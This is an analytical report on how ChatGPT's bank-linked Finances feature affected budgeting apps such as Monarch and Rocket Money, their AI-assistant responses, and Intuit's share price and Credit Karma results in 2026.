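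OpenAI's business model and record also affect trust. The Next Web questioned whether people should connect a bank account to a chatbot that also shows ads. Monarch and YNAB avoid this concern by taking no advertising income. Tom's Guide noted a class action alleging that OpenAI had shared ChatGPT data with Google and Meta. The suit concerns ChatGPT data in general and is not proof that the sharing happened. Someone who objects to OpenAI's terms could also choose another chatbot, such as Claude, whose finance feature has different privacy settings, as Chen noted.

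### Who could drop their app

The people best placed to switch from a budgeting app to Finances manage their money alone, check their spending once or twice a month and rarely edit a category. They use the app mostly as a record of past spending. Finances gives them a similar record and makes it easier to ask questions about it. An occasional error would do little harm if they checked the figures before making a large decision.

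If they switched to ChatGPT, YNAB users who assign every dollar would lose the method they pay for. Couples would lose their shared view, and people with many Monarch rules would have to rely on ChatGPT's memory instead. Rocket Money members who joined to have someone else cancel subscriptions or negotiate bills would have to do it themselves or use a separate agent. Improving ChatGPT's answers enough to raise its score on OpenAI's benchmark would not replace these missing features.

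It is harder to say whether ChatGPT could replace a dedicated app for investors. Someone who only wants to see net worth and allocation could probably switch, but someone who relies on retirement projections would have to rebuild them in conversation and check the assumptions each time. For people who don't want OpenAI to hold their bank data, a dedicated app with clearer limits on data use may be worth paying for regardless of how the features compare.

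## Did budgeting apps lose customers or revenue?

The figures published by budgeting apps and their owners do not show a loss of customers or revenue. Monarch's revenue rose by two-thirds in the first nine months of 2026, and Rocket Companies' subscription revenue was still growing in the spring. But these figures end before October 2, when OpenAI began opening Finances to free users, so they cover only the months when few people could use it.

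### Monarch's revenue

Monarch (2026) announced on October 1 that it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription income stated as a yearly rate. Sacra gives the same figure for September, up from $60 million at the end of 2025 and $30 million in 2024. Sacra's profile also mentions an acquisition that Monarch announced on October 1, so it was updated no earlier than that day and its September estimate may repeat the company's number. Monarch is private and does not have to publish accounts that would confirm the figure.

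Monarch's 67% growth covers only nine months. The same pace over a full year would be about 98%, close to the 100% Sacra gives for 2025. The full-year rate will probably be lower, because budgeting apps win many of their new customers in the first weeks of the year. Monarch added an average of $4.4 million of ARR a month in 2026, up from $2.5 million in 2025.

The table uses Monarch's prices to check whether $100 million is plausible. It shows how many subscriptions it would take to reach that amount if everyone paid the same price.

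| What each subscriber pays | Income per year | Subscriptions needed for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Standard plan, first year at half price | $50 | 2,000,000 |
| Standard plan, billed yearly | $99.99 | 1,000,000 |
| Standard plan, billed monthly at $14.99 | $179.88 | 556,000 |
| Plus plan, billed yearly | $199 | 503,000 |

Sacra counted more than 500,000 paying Monarch subscribers in March. At $99.99 a year each, 500,000 subscribers would bring in $50 million a year, less than the $60 million annual rate Monarch was earning three months earlier. Either the true number was well above 500,000 or many subscribers paid monthly. If a quarter paid monthly and nobody had a discount, the average would be about $120 a year, and 500,000 subscribers would bring in $60 million.

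At that average, Monarch would need about 833,000 subscribers to reach $100 million, or about 696,000 if 30% of them had moved to Plus. With exactly 500,000 subscribers, it would fall just short even if all of them paid for Plus. Monarch therefore almost certainly had more paying customers in September than in March, although the revenue figure isn't enough to work out how many more.

Some of the growth must also come from existing customers paying more. Monarch's *What's New* dates the Plus plan to April 20, less than four weeks before OpenAI launched Finances. Customers who joined at half price also pay about $50 more when they renew. If 100,000 of them renewed, Monarch would gain $5 million a year without adding customers.

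Timing is a bigger problem in measuring the effect of Finances, because Sacra has no estimates between December and September, and the feature launched midway between them. If Monarch's ARR grew at a steady rate, it would have been about $78 million in mid-May. But if the new year and the Plus plan had already lifted it to $90 million by then, Monarch added $30 million in the four and a half months before the launch and only $10 million in the four and a half months after it. The December and September totals would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether growth slowed sharply after the launch.

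### Copilot Money and Rocket Money

Copilot Money has more than 100,000 paying subscribers and has been profitable since 2023, according to *Andrés Ugarte*, YesPress' profile of its founder. If all of them paid the full annual price of $95, they would bring in more than $9.5 million a year. The profile is undated and gives no earlier subscriber count, so it doesn't show whether Copilot has gained or lost customers since May.

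Rocket Money's publicly listed parent, Rocket Companies, had $107.0 million in subscription revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up 24.4%, according to OpenCapital, a site that compiles company results. Most of this probably comes from Rocket Money's paid memberships. If the comparison is with the same quarter of 2025, revenue rose by about $21 million, from about $86 million.

That quarter ended on June 30, less than a week after Plus subscribers got Finances, so it can reveal little about the feature's effect.

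Even a large loss of revenue at Rocket Money would barely change its owner's total. Rocket Companies (2026) reported revenue of $2.78 billion for the second quarter, and subscriptions made up just under 4% of that. Losing a tenth of the subscription revenue would lower the total by about 0.4%, far less than mortgage lending can change from one quarter to the next.

YNAB, Quicken and Origin are private, so unlike Rocket Companies, they don't have to publish quarterly results. They can choose when to announce a subscriber count, and companies tend to announce good numbers, such as Monarch's $100 million. A budgeting app that had lost a tenth of its customers over the summer would have little reason to announce it.

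### How many people use chatbots for money

If people are leaving budgeting apps for ChatGPT, surveys might show more people using it to manage money. The most detailed surveys come from PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of a payments news site. Its report *The Money Prompt* draws on 31,447 responses to 13 monthly surveys from September 2025 to September 2026. On average, 24% of US consumers surveyed from May to September 2026 said they had used generative AI to manage money in the previous 12 months. Fifteen percent had used ChatGPT for this, 13% Gemini and 4% Claude, and some had used more than one.

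ChatGPT's share had been 17% before OpenAI added bank linking. This is weak evidence that Finances did poorly, because the surveys could hardly have detected an effect. Only Pro and Plus subscribers could link accounts during that time, and just 4.5% of US consumers pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, according to PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026). Many of those who pay for ChatGPT were probably already asking it about money, so their survey answers would not have changed when they linked a bank account.

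Claude's increase from 3% to 4% didn't come from its own bank-linked feature either, because Anthropic launched that feature about a month after the last survey (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing*, 2026). The 15% and 4% are the shares of people who use each chatbot for anything related to money, so they are a poor guide to how many have linked an account.

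The monthly results also change surprisingly quickly. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Consumers Ask AI Twice* gives the share of consumers using AI for money as 23.1% in September 2025, 26.7% in May 2026 and 22.5% in September 2026. Because respondents answer for the past 12 months, the share should change slowly. A fall of 4.2 points between May and September would require about one consumer in 24 to have used AI for money in the summer of 2025 and then not again for a year. Sampling error, which is about 1.7 points in either direction each month, could explain some of the fall, and so could people misremembering what they did 10 months ago.

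Other surveys produce much higher figures because they measure something different. The data company JD Power asked 4,000 people about their financial health, according to WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* EMARKETER's *AI is increasingly part of how consumers manage their finances* reports a survey by Plaid, which sells the connections that AI finance tools use and so benefits if use of those tools looks common.

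| Survey | What people said they had done | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS Intelligence | Used generative AI for money management | Past 12 months | 24% |
| JD Power, reported by WNYC | Turned to AI to help manage their finances | Past 3 months | 40% |
| Plaid, reported by EMARKETER | Used AI for financial tasks | Past 12 months | 55% |

JD Power's figure is higher than PYMNTS Intelligence's even though it covers a period only a quarter as long. People's behavior alone can't explain a difference this large. Someone who once asked a chatbot what an annual fee was might count that as a "financial task" but not as "money management". The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of people.

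None of these figures counts people who linked an account, and many of the tasks don't require linking one. Among people who used AI for money management from July to September, PYMNTS Intelligence found that 39% compared financial products, 39% looked for tips on saving, debt or credit, and 35% created a budget. Creating a budget is the task closest to what a budgeting app does, and roughly 8% of all consumers used AI for it. People can do this by typing their rent and salary into ChatGPT, as they did long before May.

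OpenAI's figure of more than 200 million people a month isn't a count of linked accounts either. To judge the effect on budgeting apps, we would need to know how many people in the United States linked an account and were still using Finances a few months later. It would also help to know how many of them were paying for a budgeting app when they started.

### Did chatbots replace budgeting apps?

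PYMNTS Intelligence found that four in 10 people who used AI for money management said it had fully or mostly replaced their previous approach. That approach could have been a web search, a spreadsheet, a call to the bank or a budgeting app, so the result doesn't show how many people stopped using budgeting apps.

Few of these people seem to have given up a paid app. Four in 10 of the 24% who use AI for money is nearly 10% of consumers, which would be about 26 million of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. Monarch and Copilot Money together had a little over 600,000 paying subscribers by the counts above. If even 2% of those 26 million people had given up one of these two apps, that would be 520,000 cancellations, and Monarch's revenue could not have grown as it did. Free apps such as Credit Karma could have lost far more people this way because they have many more users.

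A general survey would also be poor at detecting cancellations at Monarch. Monarch's 500,000 subscribers are about 0.2% of US adults, so a monthly survey of 2,400 people would include only four or five of them. If one canceled, the survey would appear to show a loss of 20% or more. A useful survey would have to recruit budgeting app customers and survey the same people again after their renewal dates.

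Monarch's customers are probably more likely than most people to have tried managing their money with a chatbot. Sacra describes Monarch's target market as fairly affluent households with several accounts and loans. PYMNTS Intelligence found that 27% of people who did not live paycheck to paycheck used AI for money management, compared with 20% of people who lived paycheck to paycheck and struggled to pay their bills. A household can also use both products, such as Monarch to track spending and ChatGPT to compare mortgages.

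### Losses that growth could hide

Monarch could have lost customers to Finances and still reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR). Suppose one in five of its annual subscribers also paid for ChatGPT Plus or Pro, more than four times the national rate for the three big chatbots combined. About 26% of annual plans would have come up for renewal between late June, when Plus subscribers got Finances, and the end of September. If a quarter of those ChatGPT subscribers whose plans came up for renewal had canceled Monarch, it would have lost 1.3% of its annual subscribers. If all its revenue came from annual plans, that would be about $1.3 million of ARR, or nine days of growth at its average pace for the year.

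Lost sign-ups would be just as hard to see. At the same average pace, Monarch added about $14 million of ARR from late June to the end of September. If it would have added 10% more without Finances, the loss would be about $1.4 million. Nobody outside the company could tell that its $100 million of ARR would otherwise have been $101.4 million.

ARR is also slow to reflect cancellations, because annual subscribers who turn off renewal normally stay in the total until their paid year ends. Monthly subscribers can leave much sooner, so their cancellations would be an earlier sign of trouble. Monarch could see cancellations as they happened, but an ARR announcement would not show them.

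The feature could even have helped some apps. News about Finances may have prompted people to think about tracking their money, and some of those who didn't want to give OpenAI their bank data may have chosen Monarch instead. A month before the launch, Monarch also introduced a forecasting tool that could have brought in customers anyway. Monarch's total revenue combines all of these effects.

The evidence lacks a comparison group of similar customers who could not use Finances. Monarch may have one, because it also sells subscriptions in Canada, where Finances isn't available. It could compare how often customers in each country cancel at renewal. For example, if the cancellation rate rose from 20% to 25% in the United States and from 20% to 22% in Canada, the three-percentage-point difference would be a reasonable first estimate of the effect of bank-linked chatbots. The estimate would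 be rough, because Monarch probably has far fewer customers in Canada and they use different banks.

Such a comparison would not fully separate ChatGPT's effect from those of other AI products. Perplexity, an AI search company, let users connect accounts through Plaid in April, a month before OpenAI did. Another company released a finance connector for Claude in May, and Google's Gemini added credit and spending insights in late September. Free access to Finances began one day after Monarch announced its $100 million, and Claude's own finance feature followed within weeks. Any loss that shows up in early 2027 could come from several of these products at once.

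## How did budgeting apps and other fintech companies respond?

Budgeting apps added AI assistants, more expensive plans and software that acts for the user. Much of this was under way before OpenAI released Finances on May 15, 2026, so products that came out later were not necessarily reactions to it. Monarch already had an AI assistant, Copilot Money was recruiting testers for one, and Rocket Money had been building its agent since at least December.

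| Date | Company | What it introduced | Timing relative to Finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Monarch | AI assistant | Before |
| April 2026 | Copilot Money | Test version of an assistant | Before |
| April 20, 2026 | Monarch | Plus plan at $199 a year | Before |
| May 8, 2026 | Era | Finance connector for Claude | One week before |
| Summer 2026 | Quicken | Quicken Assist | After |
| August 25, 2026 | Rocket Money | Rowan | After, but work began months before |
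| October 1, 2026 | Monarch | Purchase of MBI | After, one day before free users began getting Finances |

### Adding an AI assistant to the app

An assistant inside a budgeting app lets customers ask questions without taking their data to ChatGPT. Monarch's assistant explains changes in spending and cash flow, and Berger often asks it where spending is higher than last month. Because the assistant uses the history and corrections already in the app, it mainly gives existing customers one less reason to leave.

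Quicken Assist is a chat feature inside Quicken Simplifi that draws on the user's financial data, Simplifi's tools and live web search. It can explain what changed in a month, review subscriptions, suggest an order for paying off debts and test the effect of a large purchase. It was still in beta testing in late August, and Simplifi subscribers got it at no extra cost. But it could not carry information from one conversation to the next. A user whose partner pays half the rent would have to repeat this in each new conversation, while ChatGPT can save it as a financial memory.

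Copilot Money's *Your Money Assistant* describes software that watches a customer's finances, points out what matters without being prompted, and asks for approval before making any edits. These edits seem to be changes inside the app, such as recategorizing a transaction, so a mistake should be easy to undo. Copilot opened a waitlist for testers instead of releasing the assistant to everyone.

SoFi, an online bank and lender, introduced its own assistant, SoFi Coach, after OpenAI's launch. SoFi can use the assistant to draw customers to its loans and deposits, but a subscription app has to pay for an assistant out of its customers' fees. If each question cost the app 2 cents, for example, a customer who asked five a day would cost it $36.50 a year, more than a third of Monarch's standard price.

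### How Rowan works

Rowan is Rocket Money's AI agent, which members use by text message. For example, Rocket Companies (2026) described someone who signs up for a free month of streaming and never uses it. About three weeks later, Rowan texts to ask whether they want to cancel before the first charge. If they reply "cancel", Rowan contacts the streaming service, cancels the trial and texts back when it is done.

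Bank data alone often wouldn't show a trial like this, because there may be no charge until the free month ends. Rowan finds new trials through the member's email, according to *What Is Rowan?* (Devereux, 2026), an article on Rocket Money's site. It can also detect a $15 increase in an internet bill and offer to negotiate, or ask an airline for a refund when the in-flight wifi didn't work.

According to Anthropic's *How Rocket Money built its personal finance agent with Claude*, a small, fast AI model reads the member's reply and passes it to a subagent built for one kind of task. Ordinary code follows a fixed procedure to cancel a subscription. If the code fails, usually because a website has changed, an AI agent finds the problem and repairs the code. Claude then checks whether the cancellation went through. If it didn't, a person decides what to do next.

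With this design, an AI model doesn't have to work out the same cancellation from scratch every time, and a repair made for one member works for everyone else cancelling the same service.

Anthropic reports "near-zero hallucinations" in Rowan's beta, but it sells Rocket Money the models and does not give the number of tests or errors. The share of cancellations that failed would be more useful to members. Someone who wrongly believed Rowan had canceled a $20 subscription might stop checking and keep paying for months. Rocket Money's *Terms of service* (2026) warn that AI may not be fully accurate and that the company does not guarantee results or refunds.

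Those terms, which took effect on February 1, already covered an AI agent that people reach by text. Rocket Money's engineers recorded 11 code changes in December 2025 and 128 in July 2026. OpenAI's launch may have led Rocket Money to move faster on the project, but it cannot have been the reason the company started it.

### The authority Rowan needs

Aaron Dignan, who leads Rocket Money's work on agents, presented "the difference between knowing and acting" as Rowan's main advantage. It is also Rowan's main risk, because if an agent cancels the wrong subscription, the user may lose a discount that the provider no longer offers new customers. A wrong answer from ChatGPT about a subscription has no effect unless the user acts on it.

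A Rowan user may grant three kinds of permission that Finances does not need:

- to contact companies in the user's name, for example to cancel a service or request a refund
- to read email for signs of new trials
- to set up transfers of money.

Rocket Companies says Rowan can create automated savings transfers, so Berger's statement that Rowan doesn't move money out of a checking account seems to be wrong, or at least incomplete. In the company's example, a member asks Rowan to round up every coffee purchase to the nearest dollar and put the difference in savings.

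Rocket Money's *Put your money at ease, with Rowan* promises "Your approval, every time" for any action involving a member's money. But in the coffee example, the member approves a rule once and Rowan applies it to every later purchase. The sums are small, but a similar rule for moving spare cash into savings could leave too little in checking to pay the rent. Berger advises users to find out what an agent can do without their approval and where to see a log of its actions.

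FinRegLab (2026), a research organization, began a project on personal financial agents 12 days after OpenAI's launch. The project's topics include how much human oversight these agents need and how to handle conflicts of interest. Rowan could face such a conflict because the membership tier that includes it also gives access to Rocket Money's own savings account. If Rowan directed a member to that account when another bank paid half a percentage point more, the member would earn $50 less a year on $10,000.

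### Price and availability

Rocket Money offers Rowan only with Premium+, which costs $15 a month plus tax, according to the company's *Introduction to Premium+*. Berger paid the same amount in August but could not find an official price at the time. Rocket Money says members choose what they pay for the ordinary Premium plan, usually $7 to $14 a month, so moving up to Premium+ usually adds $1 to $8 a month. Premium+ also includes bill negotiation without a success fee, one bill at a time.

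At $180 a year before tax, Premium+ costs much more than Monarch's standard plan. A member would break even if it ended one forgotten $15-a-month subscription they would otherwise have kept for the year. But someone could join for a month, cancel their unused subscriptions and leave. To keep members paying, Rowan has to keep finding trials, price rises and refunds after the first cleanup.

Rowan is more widely available than it was in August, when Rocket Money offered it to selected subscribers and kept a waitlist. Rocket Money's *What is Rowan?* now says it is available to Premium+ members in the United States, without mentioning a waitlist. Only the primary user on a membership can sign up, and they need a US mobile number and a carrier that supports RCS, a newer form of text messaging. Spectrum Mobile and Xfinity Mobile customers can't use it for now. Members who don't see Premium+ as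 an option have to contact support.

Rowan also depends on the companies whose bills it cuts. They lose money when it cancels a subscription, so they have a reason to make its work harder. In Anthropic's *Rocket Money on building agents that fix their own code*, Dignan suggests that if an agent calls one company 30,000 times a day, the company might eventually agree to accept requests directly from Rocket Money's software. Until then, Rowan has to use the same websites and phone lines as everyone else, as would a general agent such as ChatGPT Work. Rocket Money has an advantage because it has handled cancellations for years.

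### Monarch's move beyond tracking

Monarch's Plus plan came out before Finances, but it may help Monarch compete with a free product because it offers planning tools instead of a record of past spending. A couple thinking about buying a home can add the purchase to a timeline and see how it would change their projected net worth and retirement. They can then compare the results for different dates or lower spending. According to Sacra, Plus also separates the income and costs of a side business or rental property from household spending and exports a tax report for an accountant.

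Monarch's Plus plan costs $99 a year more than its standard plan, which is almost exactly what Monarch loses when a standard customer cancels. If one customer in 20 left for ChatGPT and another one in 20 upgraded to Plus, Monarch's subscription revenue would barely change. But many people only occasionally need the kind of planning Plus offers. A couple could pay for Plus in the year they buy a home, then return to the standard plan.

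Monarch announced its purchase of MBI, formerly HMBradley, alongside its $100 million revenue milestone and presented the deal as a way to grow faster. MBI's team, which has experience in consumer banking and in automating the movement of money, will form a group called Monarch Labs to develop new products.

Sacra suggests that Monarch could eventually move a household's spare cash into savings or use it to pay off debt. Someone with $8,000 in checking and a $3,000 credit card balance at 22% pays about $660 a year in interest. Today, Monarch can point this out, but the customer has to make the payment. A product that made the payment would be worth more than $99.99 a year to this person. Monarch hasn't released such a product, which would need permission to move money, as Rowan does.

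Sacra sees a risk that new financial products could weaken one of Monarch's main selling points. Customers pay for Monarch partly because it earns nothing from the products it shows them. If it earned money on a savings account, customers would have to ask whether it recommended that account because it was the best available.

The purchase came after OpenAI's launch, but the timing is weak evidence that the launch prompted it. Monarch had raised $75 million in May 2025 and had its own reasons to expand into banking. The free rollout of Finances began the day after the purchase and can't have prompted the deal, since buying a company normally takes weeks or months.

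### Supplying chatbots instead of competing with them

Era, a personal finance startup, made its service available inside other companies' chatbots. On May 8 it released a connector, software that gives the chatbot Claude access to Era's data and tools. According to Financial IT's *Era Becomes the First Personal Finance Connector in Anthropic's Claude Directory* (2026), Claude can study a user's spending, design categories to fit it and write rules in Era that sort past and future transactions. The user can do this with one request instead of editing hundreds of transactions.

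The connector uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI software to outside services. Because ChatGPT and other chatbots support the standard, a user could set a savings goal with Claude and continue in ChatGPT without entering it again. Financial memories saved in Finances stay with OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI, Era also takes legal responsibility for financial guidance to customers on its paid plans, through a subsidiary registered as an investment adviser.

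Perplexity let people link their accounts in April, but Era later claimed in its announcement that AI had previously offered only generic advice or a dashboard. Era also said it supervised more than $250 million in user assets and liabilities, a figure that sounds larger than it is because it includes debts. Five hundred households, each with a $300,000 mortgage and $200,000 in assets, would reach $250 million.

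This strategy saves a startup the cost of building its own chatbot and gives it access to people who already use one. But the chatbot's owner can add the same service. OpenAI released Finances a week after Era's announcement, and Anthropic followed nearly six months later with Claude Personal Finance, as PYMNTS reported. Era now has to persuade people to add its connector even though both chatbots can link to users' accounts without it. Its best customers may be people who use several chatbots or want an adviser legally responsible for the advice.

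Intuit, which also offers its services inside ChatGPT, is in a stronger position because it has tax and credit products that OpenAI lacks.

### Renting AI from a competitor

Companies that keep customers in their own apps may still depend on OpenAI or Anthropic. Monarch says vendors including OpenAI power parts of its AI services, according to Sacra's *Monarch Money trust asymmetry*. Some of the money Monarch spends to compete with Finances may therefore go to OpenAI. Rowan runs on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic now has its own finance feature.

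Monarch and Rocket Money depend on their AI suppliers, but either could switch if its supplier raised prices or kept its best model for its own finance feature. Dignan and Chase Adams, Rocket Money's head of AI engineering, had built software for every major company's models before they joined. Switching would mean retesting each of Rowan's subagents, however, including those that help carry out cancellations and transfers.

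Renting a model also lets a small team build a lot. Rocket Money's Rowan team has about 23 people, 10 of them engineers. Competitors can do the same, so the AI itself is unlikely to protect Rocket Money for long. Its records of how to cancel particular services and its staff who step in when a cancellation fails should be harder to copy.

### What founders and companies said

Origin called OpenAI's feature "already late" and about three years behind dedicated AI finance products. It argued that its system was better because it sends each question to a specialist agent and runs 138 automated checks on every answer. The number of checks doesn't measure how many mistakes get past them. Origin also offered a year's access for $1. That probably wouldn't cover a year of data for even one bank login, so the offer makes sense only if enough people stay and pay full price.

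In *ChatGPT just killed CHUMP with one new feature launch*, getjarrett, the founder of a small startup that was building an AI finance tool on Plaid data, described realizing that the product was "just a new ChatGPT feature" and briefly wanting to give up. The founder then decided that OpenAI had shown the idea was worth pursuing. CHUMP had planned to build a prototype in May, test it with a small group in June and launch late that month, but after OpenAI's announcement the founder wanted to launch as soon as possible.

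CHUMP's new schedule is the clearest case of a company changing its plans because of Finances, since the founder gives OpenAI's launch as the reason. Launching a few weeks earlier could hurt CHUMP by leaving less time for the careful testing that an app handling bank data needs, and it would not make CHUMP cheaper or better known than ChatGPT.

Dignan argued more generally for specialist products, though not in direct reply to OpenAI. He expects people to use a handful of agents for the main parts of their lives instead of one agent for everything. This would suit Rocket Money, which has promised to keep Rowan focused on money. However, many people may still prefer the chatbot they already use, particularly if it is free. EMARKETER's *Rocket Money launches an Anthropic-powered virtual assistant* observes that few consumers have historically cared deeply about personal finance tools. The rest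 seem unlikely to seek out a separate finance agent unless it saves them enough money without requiring much attention.

Anthony Pompliano, an investor and entrepreneur, accused Anthropic of copying his startup. Similar features would be weak evidence of copying, because by the time Anthropic released Claude Personal Finance, OpenAI had offered linked accounts, a dashboard and a finance chat for almost six months, and several budgeting apps had offered them for longer. To support the accusation, Pompliano would need something more specific, such as a distinctive design that appeared first in his product or evidence that Anthropic had used private information about it.

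## Did the launch move fintech share prices?

The prices reported so far do not show that the launch of Finances moved fintech shares. Shares in Intuit, which owns TurboTax and Credit Karma, had their worst day since 2003 on May 21, 2026, six days after the launch. But Intuit had announced slower TurboTax sales and a 17% staff cut the evening before, and its shares had risen between the launch and that announcement.

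### Most of Intuit's fall came before the launch

Intuit's shares closed at $649.73 on November 18, 2025, the day it announced a partnership with OpenAI, according to RTTNews' *Intuit And OpenAI Partner To Bring Financial Tools Directly Into ChatGPT*. Early in 2026, investors sold shares in all kinds of software companies because they feared AI would replace those companies. Intuit was the worst performer in the S&P 500 at the start of the year, according to *Intuit was an AI pioneer. Why its stock became a SaaSpocalypse casualty* (Colvin, 2026). Intuit's chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, said its shares fell further than others because they had been trading so much better.

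| Date | Share price | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | $649.73 | Agreement with OpenAI |
| Mid-April 2026 | About $350 | A month before the launch |
| May 15 | About $393 | Pro subscribers get Finances |
| May 19 | $423.99 (day's high) | The day before Intuit's results |
| May 21 | $302.36 (day's low) | The day after the results and job cuts |
| August 25 | $358.59 (afternoon) | Just before the next results |
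| October 2 | About $281 | Free users begin getting Finances |
| Mid-October | $326.18 (just after the open) | Two weeks into the free rollout |
| November 17 | $321.10 | A bad day for large software companies |

Prices are closing prices unless marked otherwise, except for the approximate April figure. Two are calculated from reported price changes. Barchart's *Intuit Inc (INTU)* gives a loss of $73.06, or 18.59%, since May 15, which implies a close of about $393 that day. Trendlyne's *Intuit Share Price History, Seasonality, Performance Analysis, and Returns Pattern* shows a rise of $9.39 to $290.47 on the morning of Monday, October 5, so the shares must have closed at about $281 on Friday, October 2.

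Intuit's share price fell about $329 between November 2025 and November 17, 2026, and $257 of that drop, or 78%, had come by the close on launch day. The launch could not have contributed to the early losses, but investors may have sold partly because they expected chatbots to move into personal finance.

### What Intuit reported on May 20

News of Finances came out at noon in New York on a Friday, while the market was open, according to the timestamp on *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for personal finance, will let you connect bank accounts* (Mehta, 2026). By the following Tuesday, Intuit had traded almost 8% above its launch-day close. The shares could have dipped on Friday afternoon and then recovered, but we would not expect such a rise if investors had just discovered a serious new threat to the company.

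On Wednesday, after the market closed, Intuit cut its forecast for TurboTax revenue in the fiscal year to July from $5.305–5.330 billion to $5.277–5.282 billion, according to *Intuit slumps to more than five-year low on slashed TurboTax outlook* (2026). Growth in TurboTax Live, which gives customers help from a tax expert, had also slowed. Bloomberg Law's *Intuit Suffers Worst Plunge Since 2003 After Announcing Job Cuts* (2026) attributed Thursday's fall in Intuit's share price to the weaker TurboTax sales and Intuit's plan to cut about 3,000 jobs.

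Finances cannot have caused the weak TurboTax sales, because the main tax deadline on April 15 and the end of the quarter on April 30 both came before the launch. Goodarzi pointed to a shortage of returns across the industry, with about 2 million fewer than expected from economic forecasts.

Intuit also announced that it had raised its growth forecast for Credit Karma, the business that overlaps most with Finances, to about 19% for the year, up from the 10% to 13% it had expected the previous November. It raised its total revenue forecast too.

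The midpoint of the TurboTax forecast dropped by only $38 million, but the fall of $73 a share took about $20 billion off the company's value. That estimate assumes roughly 280 million shares, based on Colvin's figures of just under $100 billion in value at about $350 a share. Investors must have become more pessimistic about later years as well.

The launch may have added to that gloom. Investors who saw OpenAI enter personal finance on Friday might have found Wednesday's weak TurboTax forecast more worrying than they otherwise would have. Share prices cannot rule this out. But investors had been worrying about AI and Intuit since January, so a poor TurboTax season and large job cuts would probably have alarmed them even without the launch.

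### The tax customers Intuit lost

Goodarzi explained the TurboTax problem more fully in August, saying in Intuit's *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026) that "price is now the number one reason customers leave TurboTax." Intuit had lost what he called "quality" do-it-yourself customers (people who prepare their own returns) to cheaper providers. TurboTax units fell 2%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q4 2026* (2026).

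Those customers still had to file a return somewhere, and Finances cannot file taxes. Chatbots in general may have made it easier for them to leave. For example, someone unsure whether their home office qualifies for a deduction could ask ChatGPT, then file with a cheaper service. But this doesn't require a linked bank account, and people could already do it before May.

Intuit plans to win these customers back with lower prices and to sell TurboTax in more places, including inside AI chatbots. It accepts that it will earn less from them at first but hopes to make up the difference later, because people who use both TurboTax and Credit Karma bring in about twice as much revenue as people who use only one. Credit Karma therefore matters more to Intuit than the revenue it earns directly. If ChatGPT drew people away from Credit Karma's card offers, Intuit would find it harder to fund cheap tax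 filing.

Under the plan, Intuit also forecast that revenue growth would slow from 14% to between 9% and 10% in the new fiscal year, with TurboTax growing 2% to 3%, according to StockStory's *Intuit (INTU) Stock Trades Down, Here Is Why* (2026). Intuit's finance chief, Sandeep Aujla, expected most of the slowdown to come from desktop software, TurboTax and Credit Karma, CFO Dive reported.

Shortly before trading opened on August 26, *Intuit Sinks 12% as AI Disruption Fears Spread From TurboTax to QuickBooks* (Moadel, 2026) reported a 12% drop in Intuit's shares and linked it to fears about AI. That afternoon, StockStory put the fall at 3.2% and blamed the forecasts. Using the early figure to measure AI's effect would have greatly overstated that day's loss.

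The shares then kept falling, and by October 2 they were 22% below their price just before the August results. OpenAI added free credit scores to Finances on September 21, but investors were also still reacting to Intuit's forecasts, so the share price alone doesn't show what effect each had.

### Credit Karma's slowdown

Credit Karma's results are better evidence of a possible effect than the fall in May, because its growth slowed after the launch. Its revenue rose 16% in the quarter from May to July. In the next quarter, it rose only 9%, to $708 million, according to SmartArena's *Intuit zvýšil štvrťročné tržby o 12 % a dohodol predaj Mailchimpu* (2026). Personal loans and insurance grew, but revenue from credit cards fell.

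Intuit also cut Credit Karma's revenue forecast for the year to July 2027, to between $2.721 billion and $2.826 billion. It lowered its total revenue forecast by roughly $145 million to $199 million from the August figures and linked that reduction to the Credit Karma cut. Credit Karma earned $708 million in the first quarter, so the new range implies an average of $671 million to $706 million for each of the remaining three quarters, slightly less than in the first.

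We would expect this pattern if people had started asking ChatGPT which card to get, but the timing fits less well. Free users could not link accounts until October 2, so they had access for at most 30 of the quarter's 92 days. If Credit Karma had kept growing at 16%, it would have earned about $45 million more. If each card approval earned it $200, for example, that would be 225,000 lost approvals, which is a lot for a feature that was limited to paying subscribers for two of the three months.

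The growth in personal loans is also some evidence against a general loss of visitors to ChatGPT, since people can ask a chatbot about loans as easily as about cards. Card revenue may have fallen because card issuers paid less for new customers or approved fewer of them, or because people compared cards in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude without linking their accounts. If card revenue fell just as much at NerdWallet and LendingTree, which also earn fees from lenders, then card issuers or chatbots in general probably caused Credit Karma's decline.

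Intuit's shares still fell 10% after its results, according to Librarian Capital's investor newsletter *Intuit* (2026). The company beat expectations for revenue and profit, but cuts to its forecasts for Credit Karma and the wider consumer business put pressure on the shares, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q1 2027* (2026). If the shares were still near their November 17 price of $321 before the results, a 10% fall would leave them at about $289. Reports for early December do not give a dependable closing price.

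### A competitor that is also a customer

Intuit's multi-year agreement with OpenAI is worth more than $100 million. It gives Intuit wider use of OpenAI's models for tasks such as tax help and cash flow forecasts, and makes TurboTax, Credit Karma, QuickBooks and Mailchimp available in ChatGPT. Intuit's staff also use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies.

RTTNews does not say which company pays the $100 million, but it is most likely Intuit, because Intuit uses the models. Lenders pay Credit Karma when someone gets a card through its app in ChatGPT, and customers pay Intuit when they file with TurboTax. RTTNews mentions no commission for OpenAI on either.

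Intuit appears to have more to lose from ChatGPT competing with Credit Karma than it spends on its agreement with OpenAI. If the agreement came to $100 million over three years, it would cost Intuit about $33 million a year, less than 0.2% of its revenue. Losing 5% of Credit Karma's expected revenue would cost about $139 million a year. To gain overall, Intuit would need a good deal of new business from ChatGPT.

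In April, Goodarzi was confident that the agreement protected Intuit. He told Colvin that its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic state that "we own the customer experience and the customer relationship." That may hold for people who open an Intuit app in ChatGPT, but OpenAI still released Finances a month later, and used other suppliers for bank data and, later, credit scores.

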